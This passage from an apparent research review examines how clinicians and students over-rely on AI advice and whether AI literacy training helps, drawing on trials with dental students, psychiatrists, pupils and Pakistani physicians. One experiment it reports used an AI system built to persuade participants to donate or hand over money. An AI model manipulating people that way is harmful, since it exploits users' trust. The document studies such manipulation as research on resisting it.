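With p at 0.78, the AI was wrong in 22 of every 100 cases. For the trained students, the formula gives (0.69 − 0.83 + 0.22) / 2, or 0.04, so they rejected the AI's advice in 4 of those 22 cases and accepted it in 18, or about 82%. For the untrained students, it gives 0.07, so they rejected the wrong advice in 7 cases and accepted it in 15, or about 68%.

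| Estimates calculated from the published averages | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong predictions accepted, of about 64 | 53 | 44 |
| Right predictions rejected, of about 228 | 38 | 50 |
| Over-reliance | 82% | 68% |
| Under-reliance | 17% | 22% |

Ramezanzade and colleagues did not publish these over-reliance figures, which are estimated from their results. Rounding in the agreement and accuracy figures could move each estimate by two or three percentage points, but the value of p has a larger effect. If the AI had been right in 75% of cases, over-reliance would be 78% in the trained group and 66% in the other. If it had been right in 80%, the figures would be 85% and 70%. The 78% used for p fits these cases, because the model's published sensitivity of 62% and specificity of 83%, applied to the 68 teeth with exposure and the 224 without, give an accuracy of 78%.

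Agreement with the AI was seven points higher in the trained group and accuracy only one point higher, so the trained students must have accepted wrong advice in about three more cases out of every 100, whatever the AI's accuracy. The main weakness of this estimate is the small sample. If the difference in agreement could be due to chance, so could the difference in over-reliance. The researchers have posted the students' anonymous answers online, so anyone could count the cases of over-reliance directly instead of estimating them.

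Even so, the averages don't support the researchers' suggestion that the trained students made more reasoned decisions without developing "blind trust", and so avoided automation bias. The untrained students rejected the AI's prediction in about 24 of every 100 cases, and the prediction was right in 17 of those and wrong in 7. If training had merely led students to accept seven more of these predictions at random, about five would have been right and two wrong. The estimates for the trained group are four right and three wrong, so nothing suggests that training helped students choose which predictions to accept. Unlike Clinician B, who became warier of all advice after her imaginary course, these students may have become more accepting of all of it.

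Two parts of the lesson could explain this. The instructor compared the model with experienced dentists, and two senior dentists had scored below it on the same exercise, which gave students a good reason to defer to it. The practice session was also meant to show how the AI estimates the depth of decay and to direct students' attention to the part of the tooth it uses. That may lead students to agree with the AI more often, even when it is wrong. The trial cannot test either explanation because every trained student received the whole lesson.

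Ramezanzade and colleagues calculate that a full trial would need at least 31 students in each group to detect a difference in agreement. A trial that kept agreement as its main outcome and produced the same averages would count as a success, even though the trained students had accepted more wrong advice. A hospital might still prefer the trained students, since their accuracy was no worse and they made better use of right advice, but it could not rely on them to catch the software's mistakes.

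### Clinicians who know more about AI

Other studies provided no training and instead examined whether clinicians who already know more about AI use it better. Jackson and colleagues reviewed studies of this kind and found little evidence that prior knowledge helps. In one study, knowledge of AI made no difference to performance, and in another it was associated with worse performance.

The second of these, *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), by Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, involved 220 American clinicians, nearly 90% of them psychiatrists. They chose antidepressants for fictional patients, five times without a recommendation and 12 times with one. The researchers made up the recommendations to look like machine-learning output, using a panel of experts to decide which drugs were good and poor choices. Two-thirds of the recommendations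 were correct.

Clinicians who described themselves as "not at all familiar" with machine learning chose the recommended drug 34% of the time, while those who were "extremely familiar" chose it only 5% of the time. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, cite this difference as evidence that AI literacy reduces over-reliance. But these percentages measure how often clinicians agreed with the recommendations, whether right or wrong. If the most familiar clinicians followed only 5% of recommendations when two thirds were right, they must have rejected more than 90% of the right ones, even if they never followed a wrong one.

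Clinicians who turned down the top recommendation were not always wrong, because several antidepressants may suit the same patient. Yet the more familiar clinicians made slightly less accurate choices and were more confident. They also rated the recommendations as more useful but followed them less, so a survey of these clinicians would give a hospital a misleading picture of how they used the software.

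These results don't show what teaching does, because Jacobs and colleagues only asked clinicians how familiar they were with machine learning. More than 40% said they were very or extremely familiar with it, a high share for psychiatrists in 2019, and some may have been reporting confidence rather than knowledge. The results do undermine the assumption that people who know more about AI will notice its errors.

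A lecture followed by a case is closer to what a medical school might offer. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave an introductory lecture on what AI can and cannot do to second-year medical students who had not yet started clinical placements. The students then ranked the possible diagnoses for a case, consulted an AI chatbot and ranked them again. Of the 185 students, 65 became more accurate after using the chatbot and 26 became less accurate. The students who started out weakest improved the most.

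Students whose accuracy improved and students whose accuracy fell both said the AI had influenced them more than students whose accuracy stayed the same did. They noticed that the chatbot had changed their minds but apparently could not tell whether the change was for the better. Hayden and colleagues consider this consistent with automation bias. Every student had heard the lecture, so the exercise cannot show whether more of them would have been misled without it. It does show that hearing about AI's limitations shortly before using it did not protect every student from being misled. The researchers sensibly propose combining such teaching with case practice and teacher-led discussion, but they have not yet shown that the combination reduces over-reliance.

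### Short lessons for people outside medicine

Experiments with lay people can measure over-reliance more directly, because researchers can set tasks with clear answers. Puppart and Aru randomly assigned 36 final-year school pupils in Estonia to read one of two texts about ChatGPT. One explained how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it wisely, with screenshots of its mistakes. The other contained only a general introduction. Pupils spent an average of 4.3 minutes on the full text and 0.9 minutes on the introduction. They then solved eight mathematics puzzles, each with a screenshot of ChatGPT's answer. Four of the answers were wrong. Pupils could accept each answer or reject it and choose another.

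| | Full text (19 pupils) | Introduction only (17 pupils) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 49% | 56% |
| Right answers rejected | 37% | 19% |

The drop in over-reliance was small enough to be due to chance, but the rise in under-reliance was statistically significant. Pupils who had read only the introduction accepted right answers 25 percentage points more often than wrong ones, compared with 14 points for those who had read the full text. If anything, the lesson made pupils worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. They did not take longer to decide either, so there is no sign that the warning led them to check more carefully.

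Puppart and Aru tested too few pupils to rule out that the text reduced over-reliance by a useful amount. They also excluded five pupils who had spent less than 30 seconds on the full text, which may have made it look more effective. Excluding them is reasonable in an experiment about how the text affects people who read it, but hospital records would still list a doctor who clicked through a module in 30 seconds as trained.

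Some earlier texts were more effective. Puppart and Aru describe a 2021 experiment by Chiang and Yin in which a short text reduced over-reliance by warning people that an AI performs worse on unfamiliar kinds of data. They also describe a 2023 study by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text on AI reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. Brief teaching can therefore work on some tasks, despite the Estonian result.

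The content of the text may partly explain the difference. Chiang and Yin warned people where to expect errors, and *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) reports that this reduced over-reliance particularly in unfamiliar cases. A general warning doesn't identify which cases are risky, but a radiologist who learns that a tool does badly on scans from an older machine can act on that if she knows which machine took the scan.

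The learner's skill also seems to matter. *Knowing About Knowing* also summarises a 2022 study in which Chiang and Yin gave people a tutorial on machine learning. Afterwards, people who performed well at the task relied less on wrong advice, but those who performed poorly did not change. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) notes that AI literacy teaching has worked only for people with certain characteristics. This is a problem for hospitals because the clinicians who most need protection from wrong advice are often those least able to judge a case on their own, like the inexperienced readers in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues.

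Vicente and Matute obtained better results with an even shorter intervention, a warning message. They invented a disease and asked people to diagnose it from pictures of tissue samples, based on whether there were more dark or light cells. A fictitious AI system advised them on the first 60 samples. Its errors all went one way for each participant, either wrongly reporting disease or wrongly ruling it out. Participants then judged 25 more samples without help, which showed whether they had picked up the AI's bias.

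In an experiment with 198 people, those given a general warning about errors and biases in AI picked up less of the AI's bias. In the next experiment, people who had the AI and the warning still made more errors than people who worked without AI, so the warning gave only partial protection.

The warning was also unusually likely to work in this task, because anyone who grew suspicious could look at the cells again and apply a simple rule. Vicente and Matute report that in their earlier study with a similar task, people did well without assistance and the AI's errors were easy to notice. Clinicians often lack such a rule, so a doctor warned about a treatment suggestion may recheck the patient's record and still be unable to tell whether the suggestion is wrong.

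### A longer workshop with practice

Lessons that include practice may do more, though they also take more time. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, studied a two-hour workshop at a French middle school, about twice the length of a short module. Pupils learned how chatbots produce text and why they fail, then discussed faulty answers together. In small groups, they then predicted whether a given prompt would produce a good answer, tried it, judged the result and revised the prompt if necessary. Two days later, they solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of these prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

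The researchers compared 76 pupils who had attended the workshop with 40 who had not. The workshop group accepted 52% of the incomplete prompts, compared with 67% for the other group. The workshop group also accepted fewer of the good prompts, 74% compared with 79%, but that difference could be due to chance. After accepting an incomplete prompt, workshop pupils asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. They were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct, and their final answers were modestly better.

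The pupils seem to have become more selective, which is encouraging. The evidence is less clear for the prompts alone, since a statistical test did not show that the workshop affected incomplete prompts more than good ones. The evidence is stronger for the pupils' judgements of the answers, which are closer to what a clinician does with AI advice. But a clinician using a mammography tool has no prompt to rewrite and cannot ask the software a follow-up question.

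The comparison was not randomised either, because the school's timetable determined which classes attended the workshop. The analysis also excludes 27 pupils who attended but missed the later test. Differences between the classes, or between the pupils who took the later test and those who missed it, could account for part of the result. The study also cannot separate the effect of explaining how chatbots fail from the effect of practising with prompts and answers.

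### Knowledge, trust and wrong advice

A lesson can affect knowledge, trust and behaviour differently, as in an experiment reported in *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 274 American adults either to watch a video on the history of AI or to complete an interactive tutorial in which they played the part of a language model in training, with tasks such as predicting the next word of a text and choosing the better of two answers. Each participant then interacted with an AI system that tried to get them to donate to charity, hand over money for no stated reason or book a particular hotel.

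People who had taken the tutorial rated their own AI literacy higher, at 55.2 against 51.4 out of 70 on a ten-question scale. Trust in AI fell by a similar amount after the tutorial and after the video, which Fan and colleagues suggest was because both lessons discussed AI's limitations. The odds that the AI would persuade someone were nevertheless 42% lower after the tutorial, so measuring only trust would have made the tutorial look no better than the video.

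Resisting persuasion is a different skill from rejecting a wrong diagnosis. Donating to charity is not an error, yet a person who refuses every request will look well protected in such a test. People who had taken the tutorial gave in less often in all three situations, including the charitable one, which could simply reflect general wariness. They may have been somewhat more selective, because among people who paid, those who had taken the tutorial gave more to the charity and less to the system that asked for money without a reason. But this comparison includes only people who agreed to pay, and those in the tutorial group may have differed from the others in other ways.

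A hospital can learn even less about reliance from questionnaires. In the French study, pupils' answers about AI and about their own thinking did not reliably predict how they used the chatbot. The Estonian pupils who had read the full text felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not significantly better informed about its limitations, and their over-reliance did not clearly change. Jackson and colleagues cite only one study on educational interventions, by de Oliveira and colleagues in 2025, which involved mental health professionals and a system for suicide prevention. The teaching did not affect the professionals' trust in AI, but this result does not show how they handled its wrong advice.

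In Copenhagen, by contrast, Ramezanzade and colleagues inferred greater trust from students' greater agreement with the software, without asking the students how much they trusted it. The students may have trusted the software more, or they may have learned to read the X-rays the way it did. If trust was the cause, the instructor could say less about the AI's strengths and more about the cases it gets wrong. If the students had learned to read X-rays like the software, she would need to teach them to form their own view of a tooth.

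### Online and in-person teaching

The experiments do not show whether online or in-person modules work better. The dental students had an instructor to themselves for an hour, and the French pupils attended a workshop in class. The Estonian pupils read a text online, and the American adults used a tutorial on a website. The lessons also differed in length, content, learners and tests, any of which could explain a difference in results. A fair comparison would randomly assign clinicians to take the same lesson online or in person, then give them all the same mix of right and wrong advice.

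Personal sessions may well work better, because an instructor can see that someone has stopped paying attention, answer a question or correct a misunderstanding. The pupils who rushed through the Estonian text had nobody to stop them. However, Ramezanzade and colleagues acknowledge that personal sessions may be costly and difficult to provide on a larger scale. An online module can require users to answer questions before they continue, but the dental students also had to pass a quiz, and it did not make them noticeably better at rejecting wrong predictions.

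Extra hours may not solve the problem either, as the trial of physicians who had taken a 20-hour course suggests.

How long the effect lasts is even less certain. Puppart and Aru, like Fan and colleagues, tested people in the same session as the lesson. Clerc and colleagues tested pupils two days after the lesson and call for longer studies of what pupils retain. A hospital that repeats its AI module once a year is assuming that the effect lasts a year, about 180 times the longest delay in these studies.

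## Over-reliance among physicians with 20 hours of AI training

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, Ayesha Ali and colleagues at the Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS) in Pakistan ran two randomised trials with physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training. In the access trial, physicians who could use a chatbot diagnosed written cases far better than physicians who could not. In the planted-error trial, the researchers put mistakes into some of the chatbot's advice, and physicians who received the flawed advice scored 14 percentage points lower than those who did not. Every physician in both trials had taken the training, so neither comparison measures its effect or shows whether a full course works better than an hour of teaching.

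### What the training covered

The training was about large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It covered what the models can do, how to write prompts for them and how to evaluate their output critically, according to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the preprint of the planted-error trial. LUMS says physicians in the access trial also learned to recognise when the AI is wrong.

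The 20-hour course that participants completed also included practice. The planted-error trial required physicians to have at least ten hours of instruction, including hands-on work on prompts and on evaluating content, according to its ClinicalTrials.Veeva registry entry, *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*. The course falls somewhere between AI literacy training and onboarding, since it taught general habits but focused on the type of chatbot the physicians later used.

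However, the entry rules required only that physicians had completed a course. They set no pass mark and no limit on how long ago the course had ended, so some of these physicians may have been much better than others at spotting bad AI output.

### What trained physicians gained from a chatbot

In the access trial, described in *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, Qazi and colleagues randomly assigned 60 licensed physicians to use their usual resources either with or without ChatGPT-4o. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *The Impact of Large Language Models on Diagnostic Reasoning*, the physicians without the chatbot could still search PubMed, a database of medical research, or Google with its AI summaries excluded. Everyone had 75 minutes for up to six vignettes, which are written patient cases.

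For each vignette, physicians listed three possible diagnoses, with findings for and against each. They then chose the most likely diagnosis and proposed next steps. Graders scored the answers without knowing which group each physician was in.

Among the 58 physicians who finished, those with ChatGPT-4o scored 71.4% on average and those without it scored 42.6%, a difference of 27.5 points after statistical adjustment. Both groups spent about ten minutes on each case, so extra time does not explain the improvement. Final diagnoses were also more accurate with the chatbot, by 34.3 points, according to AcademicJobs' *Cheap AI Chatbots Transform Medical Diagnoses in Low-Resource Areas*, a report on the version published in Nature Health in February 2026.

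Qazi and colleagues conclude that their result underscores the need for AI education. The result is good evidence for giving trained physicians access to a chatbot. But the physicians who scored 42.6% had taken the same training, so the 27.5-point difference is the chatbot's effect on trained physicians. Untrained physicians might have gained just as much from the chatbot.

### Why training seemed to explain the gain

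An earlier American trial could still be taken as evidence that the training helped. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) describe how, at the end of 2023, they gave half of 50 physicians access to GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, without a course like the Pakistani one. Twenty-nine of the 50 used such chatbots less than once a month, if at all. The median score was only two points higher with access, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored far higher than either group of physicians.

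Andrew Parsons, one of Goh's co-authors, said in UVA Health's *Does AI Improve Doctors’ Diagnoses?* that the results "likely mean that we need formal training in how best to use AI." The Pakistani physicians had formal training and gained a great deal.

| | Goh and colleagues | Access trial in Pakistan |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 50 | 58 who finished |
| AI course | Not part of the trial | 20 hours for both groups |
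| Chatbot | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
| Time for up to six cases | 60 minutes | 75 minutes |
| Score with usual resources only | 74% | 42.6% |
| Score with the chatbot | 76% | 71.4% |
| Score of the chatbot alone | 92% | 82.9% |

In the American trial, the chatbot alone scored 18 points higher than physicians without it, and physicians who used it scored 2 points higher. In Pakistan, the chatbot's lead was about 40 points, and physicians who used it gained about 29. The trained physicians in Pakistan therefore gained a much larger share of the chatbot's lead. The American scores are medians and the Pakistani scores are averages, but the difference between the two results is too large for that to matter much.

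The trained Pakistani physicians also had more reason to use the chatbot. The American physicians scored 74% with their usual resources, slightly more than the Pakistani physicians scored with a chatbot. Physicians who already have a good answer have less to gain from advice and more reason to keep their own answer. The two trials also used different models, took place more than a year apart and gave physicians different amounts of time. Any of these differences could explain part of the gap, and physicians were not randomly assigned to the trained group in Lahore or the untrained group in the United States.

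Subgroup results from the two trials point in opposite directions. American physicians who used chatbots more than once a month gained about five points from access, while less frequent users gained nothing, although both estimates were very imprecise. In Pakistan, infrequent users gained the most, according to AcademicJobs, which cites this as evidence that training is valuable. But frequent and infrequent users had taken the same course, so the comparison cannot show whether infrequent users gained more because of the training or because they had more to learn from the chatbot.

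Physicians can also benefit from a chatbot without a long course. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, another trial by researchers at Stanford University and two other American institutions, 92 physicians answered open-ended questions about how to manage patients. Those with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it, and the intervention did not include a course. Goh's result is therefore a poor guide to how much untrained physicians in general would gain. In 2026, *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* described the early randomised trials as divergent.

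### What happened when the advice was wrong

The access trial could not show whether physicians noticed the chatbot's mistakes, because the researchers did not alter its advice. They ran the planted-error trial between June and August 2025 and published it in NEJM AI in 2026. They recruited 44 trained physicians and gave them advice from ChatGPT-4o on the same six vignettes. For 22 of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three vignettes, while the other 22 saw advice with no planted errors. The researchers wanted the errors to be subtle but serious, and ones a trained doctor should be able to identify.

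Physicians could ignore the advice, but about 70% in each group chose to consult it, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research. Physicians could also check the advice against conventional resources, and they had 75 minutes in total, or more than 12 minutes per case.

| | No planted errors | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
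| Correct top-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

The adjusted differences come from a statistical model, which is why they are larger than the differences between the two columns. Both groups saw the same vignettes, so harder cases cannot explain the difference, although they might in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. The physicians had been taught to evaluate AI output, could check it elsewhere and did not have to look at it, but its errors still lowered their scores.

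The two rows of the table are not independent findings, because the reasoning score depends heavily on the top-choice diagnosis. In the scoring scheme that Syfrah (2025) reproduces from the trial's registry entry, the best top-choice diagnosis earns 18 points, while each plausible diagnosis, correct finding or correct next step earns one. If a physician gives one finding for and one against each of three diagnoses, the top choice makes up 60% of the total.

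An earlier registration of the same trial, AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), gave the best top-choice diagnosis only two points, as Goh and colleagues had. The heavier weighting is defensible because the leading diagnosis often determines the patient's treatment. But it means scores in the planted-error trial cannot be compared directly with those in the access trial, which Akhtar's *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (2025) registered with the lighter weighting.

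### How much each wrong suggestion cost

The 14-point difference is an average over six cases, and only three of them had wrong advice. If the errors did not affect answers on the other three, the whole loss fell on half the cases:

average loss = (loss with right advice + loss with wrong advice) / 2

14.0 = (0 + loss with wrong advice) / 2

loss with wrong advice = 28 points

The assumption that answers on the other three cases stayed the same may be false. A physician who catches an error might become suspicious and reject good advice on the next case. If this lowered the group's score by 4 points on each case with right advice, the loss on each case with wrong advice would be 24 points. If catching an error instead made the group more careful and raised its score on the cases with right advice by 4 points each, the loss would be 32 points.

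Physicians who never consulted the chatbot could not have been misled by it. If they made up about 30% of the group, the 28-point loss came entirely from the other 70%, who lost an average of about 40 points per wrong case. This estimate is rough because NEJM Clinician gives only an approximate share, and some physicians may have consulted the chatbot on only some cases.

The top-choice diagnoses give a rough upper limit on over-reliance. Suppose physicians who saw planted errors still chose the correct diagnosis in 90.5% of the cases with correct advice. Their overall average of 76.1% would then mean they chose correctly in about 62% of the cases with wrong advice. They therefore accepted at most about 38% of the wrong advice, since they could have made some of their mistakes without following the chatbot. Using the adjusted difference instead raises that limit to about 46%.

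These physicians therefore seem to have resisted wrong advice more often than they followed it. The limit was far higher for the inexperienced mammogram readers, but the tasks and errors were so different that the comparison is weak evidence about training.

The 14-point loss does not predict how much errors would lower performance in a clinic. If the chatbot were wrong in one case out of ten instead of one in two, and each error still lowered the score by 28 points, the average loss would be 2.8 points. The loss per error might also change, because rarer errors could mislead physicians more often and more obvious ones presumably less often.

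### Misleading advice and missing help

Qazi and colleagues attribute the lower scores to automation bias, which probably explains at least part of the difference. But the physicians who did better received correct advice on all six cases, so the comparison combines two effects. Wrong advice may have drawn physicians away from diagnoses they would otherwise have made. It also replaced correct advice that might have helped physicians who were stuck.

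The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show how much the wrong advice harmed physicians' diagnoses. Physicians chose the correct diagnosis in an estimated 62% of cases with wrong advice. If they would have been right in 80% of those cases without the chatbot, the wrong advice misled them in at least 18% of the cases. If they would have been right in only 62%, the wrong advice did no harm on balance, and the whole difference came from not getting the help of correct advice.

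The access trial suggests that the lack of correct advice could explain much of it, since Pakistani physicians without a chatbot scored far below those with one. A precise estimate isn't possible because that trial used a lighter weighting and possibly different vignettes.

The simplest way to separate the two effects would be to count how often physicians named the wrong diagnosis that the researchers had planted, because a physician who was merely stuck would seldom arrive at it by chance. Outsiders could do this count with the students' answers from the Copenhagen trial, but they cannot do it for this study because, according to the registry entry, the researchers will not share data on individual participants.

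### What the trial says about training

In the newsletter AI-Rx, Patel goes too far in calling the result a "reduction from AI exposure" and in concluding that automation bias is "a neurobiology problem" that education cannot fix. Both groups were exposed to AI, and the one without planted errors scored high. Since everyone had taken the course, the trial also cannot show that education made no difference. Untrained physicians might have lost the same 28 points on each wrong case, or they might have lost 50, in which case the course would have prevented nearly half the harm. They might also have lost less, if the course made physicians more willing to consult the chatbot and accept its advice.

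The result shows that trained physicians remain susceptible to wrong advice, so completing AI literacy training does not mean a physician can be counted on to catch the software's mistakes. A hospital that uses a course certificate as its only safeguard would be relying on training that failed even when physicians had ample time and the researchers expected trained doctors to be able to find the errors.

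The trial's small size does not change that conclusion much. It included 44 physicians rather than the planned 50, but that was enough to detect the effect of the errors. The size matters more for how precisely the trial measured the effect and how well the result would apply to other doctors. All 44 physicians worked in one country and were volunteers who had already completed an AI course.

The implications for short modules are less clear. Twenty hours of training did not fully prevent over-reliance, which is a reason to doubt any vendor who promises that a one-hour lesson will. But hours are a crude measure of teaching. About a third of the listed topics in the Pakistani course concerned prompts, and skill with prompts could hardly help in the planted-error trial because the researchers supplied the chatbot's recommendations. An hour on the errors that a particular product tends to make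 could conceivably protect clinicians better than a long general course, but nobody has tested such a lesson against the Pakistani course.

### Wrong information from any source

In a commentary in the same issue of NEJM AI as the planted-error trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information harms a doctor's reasoning whatever its source. A wrong laboratory result, or a confident but mistaken opinion from a senior colleague, will also lead to worse diagnoses. On this view, the trial showed that bad information leads to bad decisions, which is much less surprising than a particular tendency to over-rely on AI.

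The trial cannot show whether physicians followed the wrong advice because it came from a chatbot or would also have followed it from a colleague. To find out, researchers would have to give physicians the same wrong diagnosis and tell some that it came from a chatbot and others that it came from a colleague. If both groups followed it equally often, the source would not matter.

Whether a doctor would have been equally misled by a colleague makes little difference to patients, but it matters more for what a course should teach. If physicians follow wrong chatbot advice for the same reasons they follow other wrong advice, lessons on how language models work may help less than practice in testing a diagnosis against the evidence. For example, a physician needs no knowledge of AI to ask which of the patient's symptoms the suggested diagnosis fails to explain.

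Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu also argue that training should not aim for blanket scepticism, and the access trial supports them. Access to ChatGPT-4o raised scores in that trial by 27.5 points on average, which already accounts for any mistakes the model made on its own. A physician who ignored chatbots because of the planted-error result would lose that help, and her decisions would get worse overall, as clinician B's did.

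Instead of scepticism, they propose a framework that sorts interactions between clinicians and AI into four zones by performance. One is an AI-dominant zone, where the AI outperforms the clinician. The proposal shifts attention from how doctors feel about AI to how well the doctor and the software each perform, which hospitals can measure. They would have to assess clinicians alone, the AI alone and the two together.

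Training would need to prepare clinicians differently depending on how well they and the AI perform a task, alone and together. When the AI does better alone, a clinician who keeps correcting it may do more harm than good. Clinicians who do better alone have little reason to defer to it. A combination that beats both is worth setting up even if it takes more time, while a task that both do badly needs a different solution, such as a specialist or another test.

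In the access trial, ChatGPT-4o alone did better on average than the physicians who used it, scoring 82.9% against their 71.4%. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three other trials in which physicians working with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone. According to a Medical Economics account of a 2026 essay in JAMA, when AI is better than people, adding a person to double-check it makes the results significantly worse. The account attributes this partly to algorithm aversion, which is especially strong among highly trained experts.

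An AI that outperforms physicians on average can still do worse for a particular patient. The physicians in the access trial outperformed the chatbot in 31% of cases. Qazi told LUMS that these cases involved "red flags, contextual factors, which the AI seems to have missed". A hospital that let the AI decide everything because it was better overall would have lost the physicians' contribution in those cases. A physician seeing a patient can't look up whether to rely on the AI, because that depends on whether it is right in that case.

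Written cases also favour the chatbot. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, each vignette already contained the history, examination and test results, so nobody had to decide what to ask the patient. A researcher also refined the prompt used when the chatbot worked alone, while physicians wrote their own prompts. According to UVA Health, the researchers expect ChatGPT to do less well in real life. A task may therefore be AI-dominant in written cases but not in clinical practice.

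The four zones are more useful to a hospital organising work than to a clinician deciding whether to accept a suggestion. A hospital can use them to identify where checking is likely to help, but the clinician still has to recognise when a suggestion is wrong. *Human AI Dyads Need New Evaluation Models* reports a related proposal by Rodman and Zwaan in BMJ Quality & Safety that researchers test whether a clinician and AI together perform better than human reasoning alone. The physicians in the access trial would pass that test easily. They could also pass it while accepting most of the chatbot's errors, as long as the errors were rare, so researchers would still have to report over-reliance separately.

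### A trial of training itself

To measure a course's effect, researchers would have to recruit physicians who have not taken it and randomly assign half to take it before the test. The other half could take it afterwards, so that nobody misses out. Both groups would work through the same mix of cases, some with correct advice and some with incorrect. The Copenhagen trial had this basic design on a much smaller scale.

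Some cases should come with no advice. Otherwise researchers could not tell whether physicians erred because wrong advice misled them or because they lacked correct advice, and might mistake better diagnostic skill for better resistance to wrong advice. Each vignette should appear with correct advice for some physicians, wrong advice for others and none for the rest, so that the cases are equally hard in all three conditions.

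The table gives invented results for such a trial, as the share of cases in which physicians choose the correct diagnosis.

| | Right advice | No advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained physicians | 90% | 65% | 45% |
| Trained, and better at spotting wrong advice | 90% | 65% | 60% |
| Trained, and warier of all advice | 80% | 65% | 55% |
| Trained, and better at diagnosis in general | 95% | 80% | 60% |

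Wrong advice lowers untrained physicians' accuracy by 20 percentage points compared with no advice. The drop is only 5 points for physicians who have learned to spot wrong advice and 10 points for those who have become warier. However, right advice raises the warier physicians' accuracy by only 15 points, down from 25. Physicians who are simply better at diagnosis get 60% right with wrong advice, the same as those who have learned to spot it. But wrong advice still lowers their accuracy by 20 points, which can be measured only by including cases without advice.

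The trial would not have to be very large. Suppose that untrained physicians accept half of all wrong advice, trained ones accept 35%, and each physician sees six wrong suggestions. About 42 physicians in each group would then give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This estimate allows for a moderate correlation of 0.1 between answers from the same physician, which is within the range that Goh and colleagues assumed. Such answers tend to be similar, so six from one physician are less informative than six from different physicians. If training reduced acceptance only to 40%, the trial would need about 96 physicians in each group.

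Each physician would need three hours, probably in two sessions, to complete six cases of each kind at about ten minutes per case. The training would take more time, since 42 physicians taking a 20-hour course would spend 840 hours on it. Researchers could add a third group that spends the same 20 hours on diagnosis, without any teaching about AI. If that group resisted wrong advice just as well, hospitals would have reason to spend the time on medical training instead. A second test several months later, with new cases, would show whether any benefit had lasted.

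Teams already working on the problem could run such a trial. The same group recruited 72 physicians for *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial of warning signals, but all of them had already had AI training.

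## Practice on cases where the AI is wrong

Watching a system fail may teach people when to doubt it, even if a warning that it can fail has little effect. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tested this with 24 people running a simulated control system with an automated aid. Those who had met the aid's failures during training checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards. However, such training did not protect everyone from over-reliance. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, review this experiment and two similar ones, in which between 20% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis from the aid.

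### Failures in the control room

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, ran one of the other two. Engineering students looked after the life support system of a simulated spacecraft. When something broke, a diagnostic aid raised an alarm, named the fault and suggested a repair. The students had spent a four-hour session learning to find and manage faults themselves, and they could check the aid's diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs.

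The researchers warned all the students that the aid might fail and told them to cross-check it. For half of them, the aid also missed two of the ten faults during training, and the experimenter told them afterwards how well they had detected the faults. Everyone then worked with the aid for 100 minutes. It handled 11 of the 14 faults correctly, missed the tenth and the thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the last.

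| | Warned only | Warned, and met missed faults in training |
|---|---|---|
| Checks per minute while no alarm was on | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first fault that the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault that the aid missed | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

Two failures in training prepared most students for the first missed fault, but most students who received only a warning were unprepared. The gap nearly closed after that fault, probably because the warned students learned the same lesson from it.

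Practice with missed faults did not protect students from accepting a wrong diagnosis. In a 2006 experiment by Bahner and colleagues, trainees who encountered wrong diagnoses in training later checked diagnoses more carefully, but they did not monitor the system more closely when no alarm was on. Another experiment tested 45 people a week after 3.5 hours of training, and those who had practised with an aid that missed faults were still very prone to accept a wrong diagnosis.

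The same may be true of mammography. A radiologist who practises on cancers the software missed may learn to search unmarked images, yet still accept the software's rating of category 4 (suspicious) for a healthy breast. A course would need to include both missed cancers and false alarms.

Results are much better when the failure people see during training matches the one they face later. Reichenbach and colleagues used the same kind of simulation with 88 engineering students, who first had to pass a test of their own fault-finding skills. The aid gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. After five or twenty correct diagnoses, it gave everyone a wrong one. Of the students who had already seen it fail, 4.5% followed this diagnosis, compared with 20.4% of the others, although the researchers had warned both groups.

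One failure therefore changed behaviour for up to two hours. Among students who worked through all twenty correct diagnoses, those who had seen the early failure looked at 97% of the information they needed to verify each diagnosis, compared with 92% for the others, and did not take significantly longer. Few students made the mistake (two and nine), so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

More checking would not have prevented every error, because five of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had already looked at all the information that contradicted it. Four of them seem not to have taken it in, and one noticed the contradiction but followed the aid anyway. A hospital that recorded only whether a radiologist opened the earlier scans would miss this kind of mistake.

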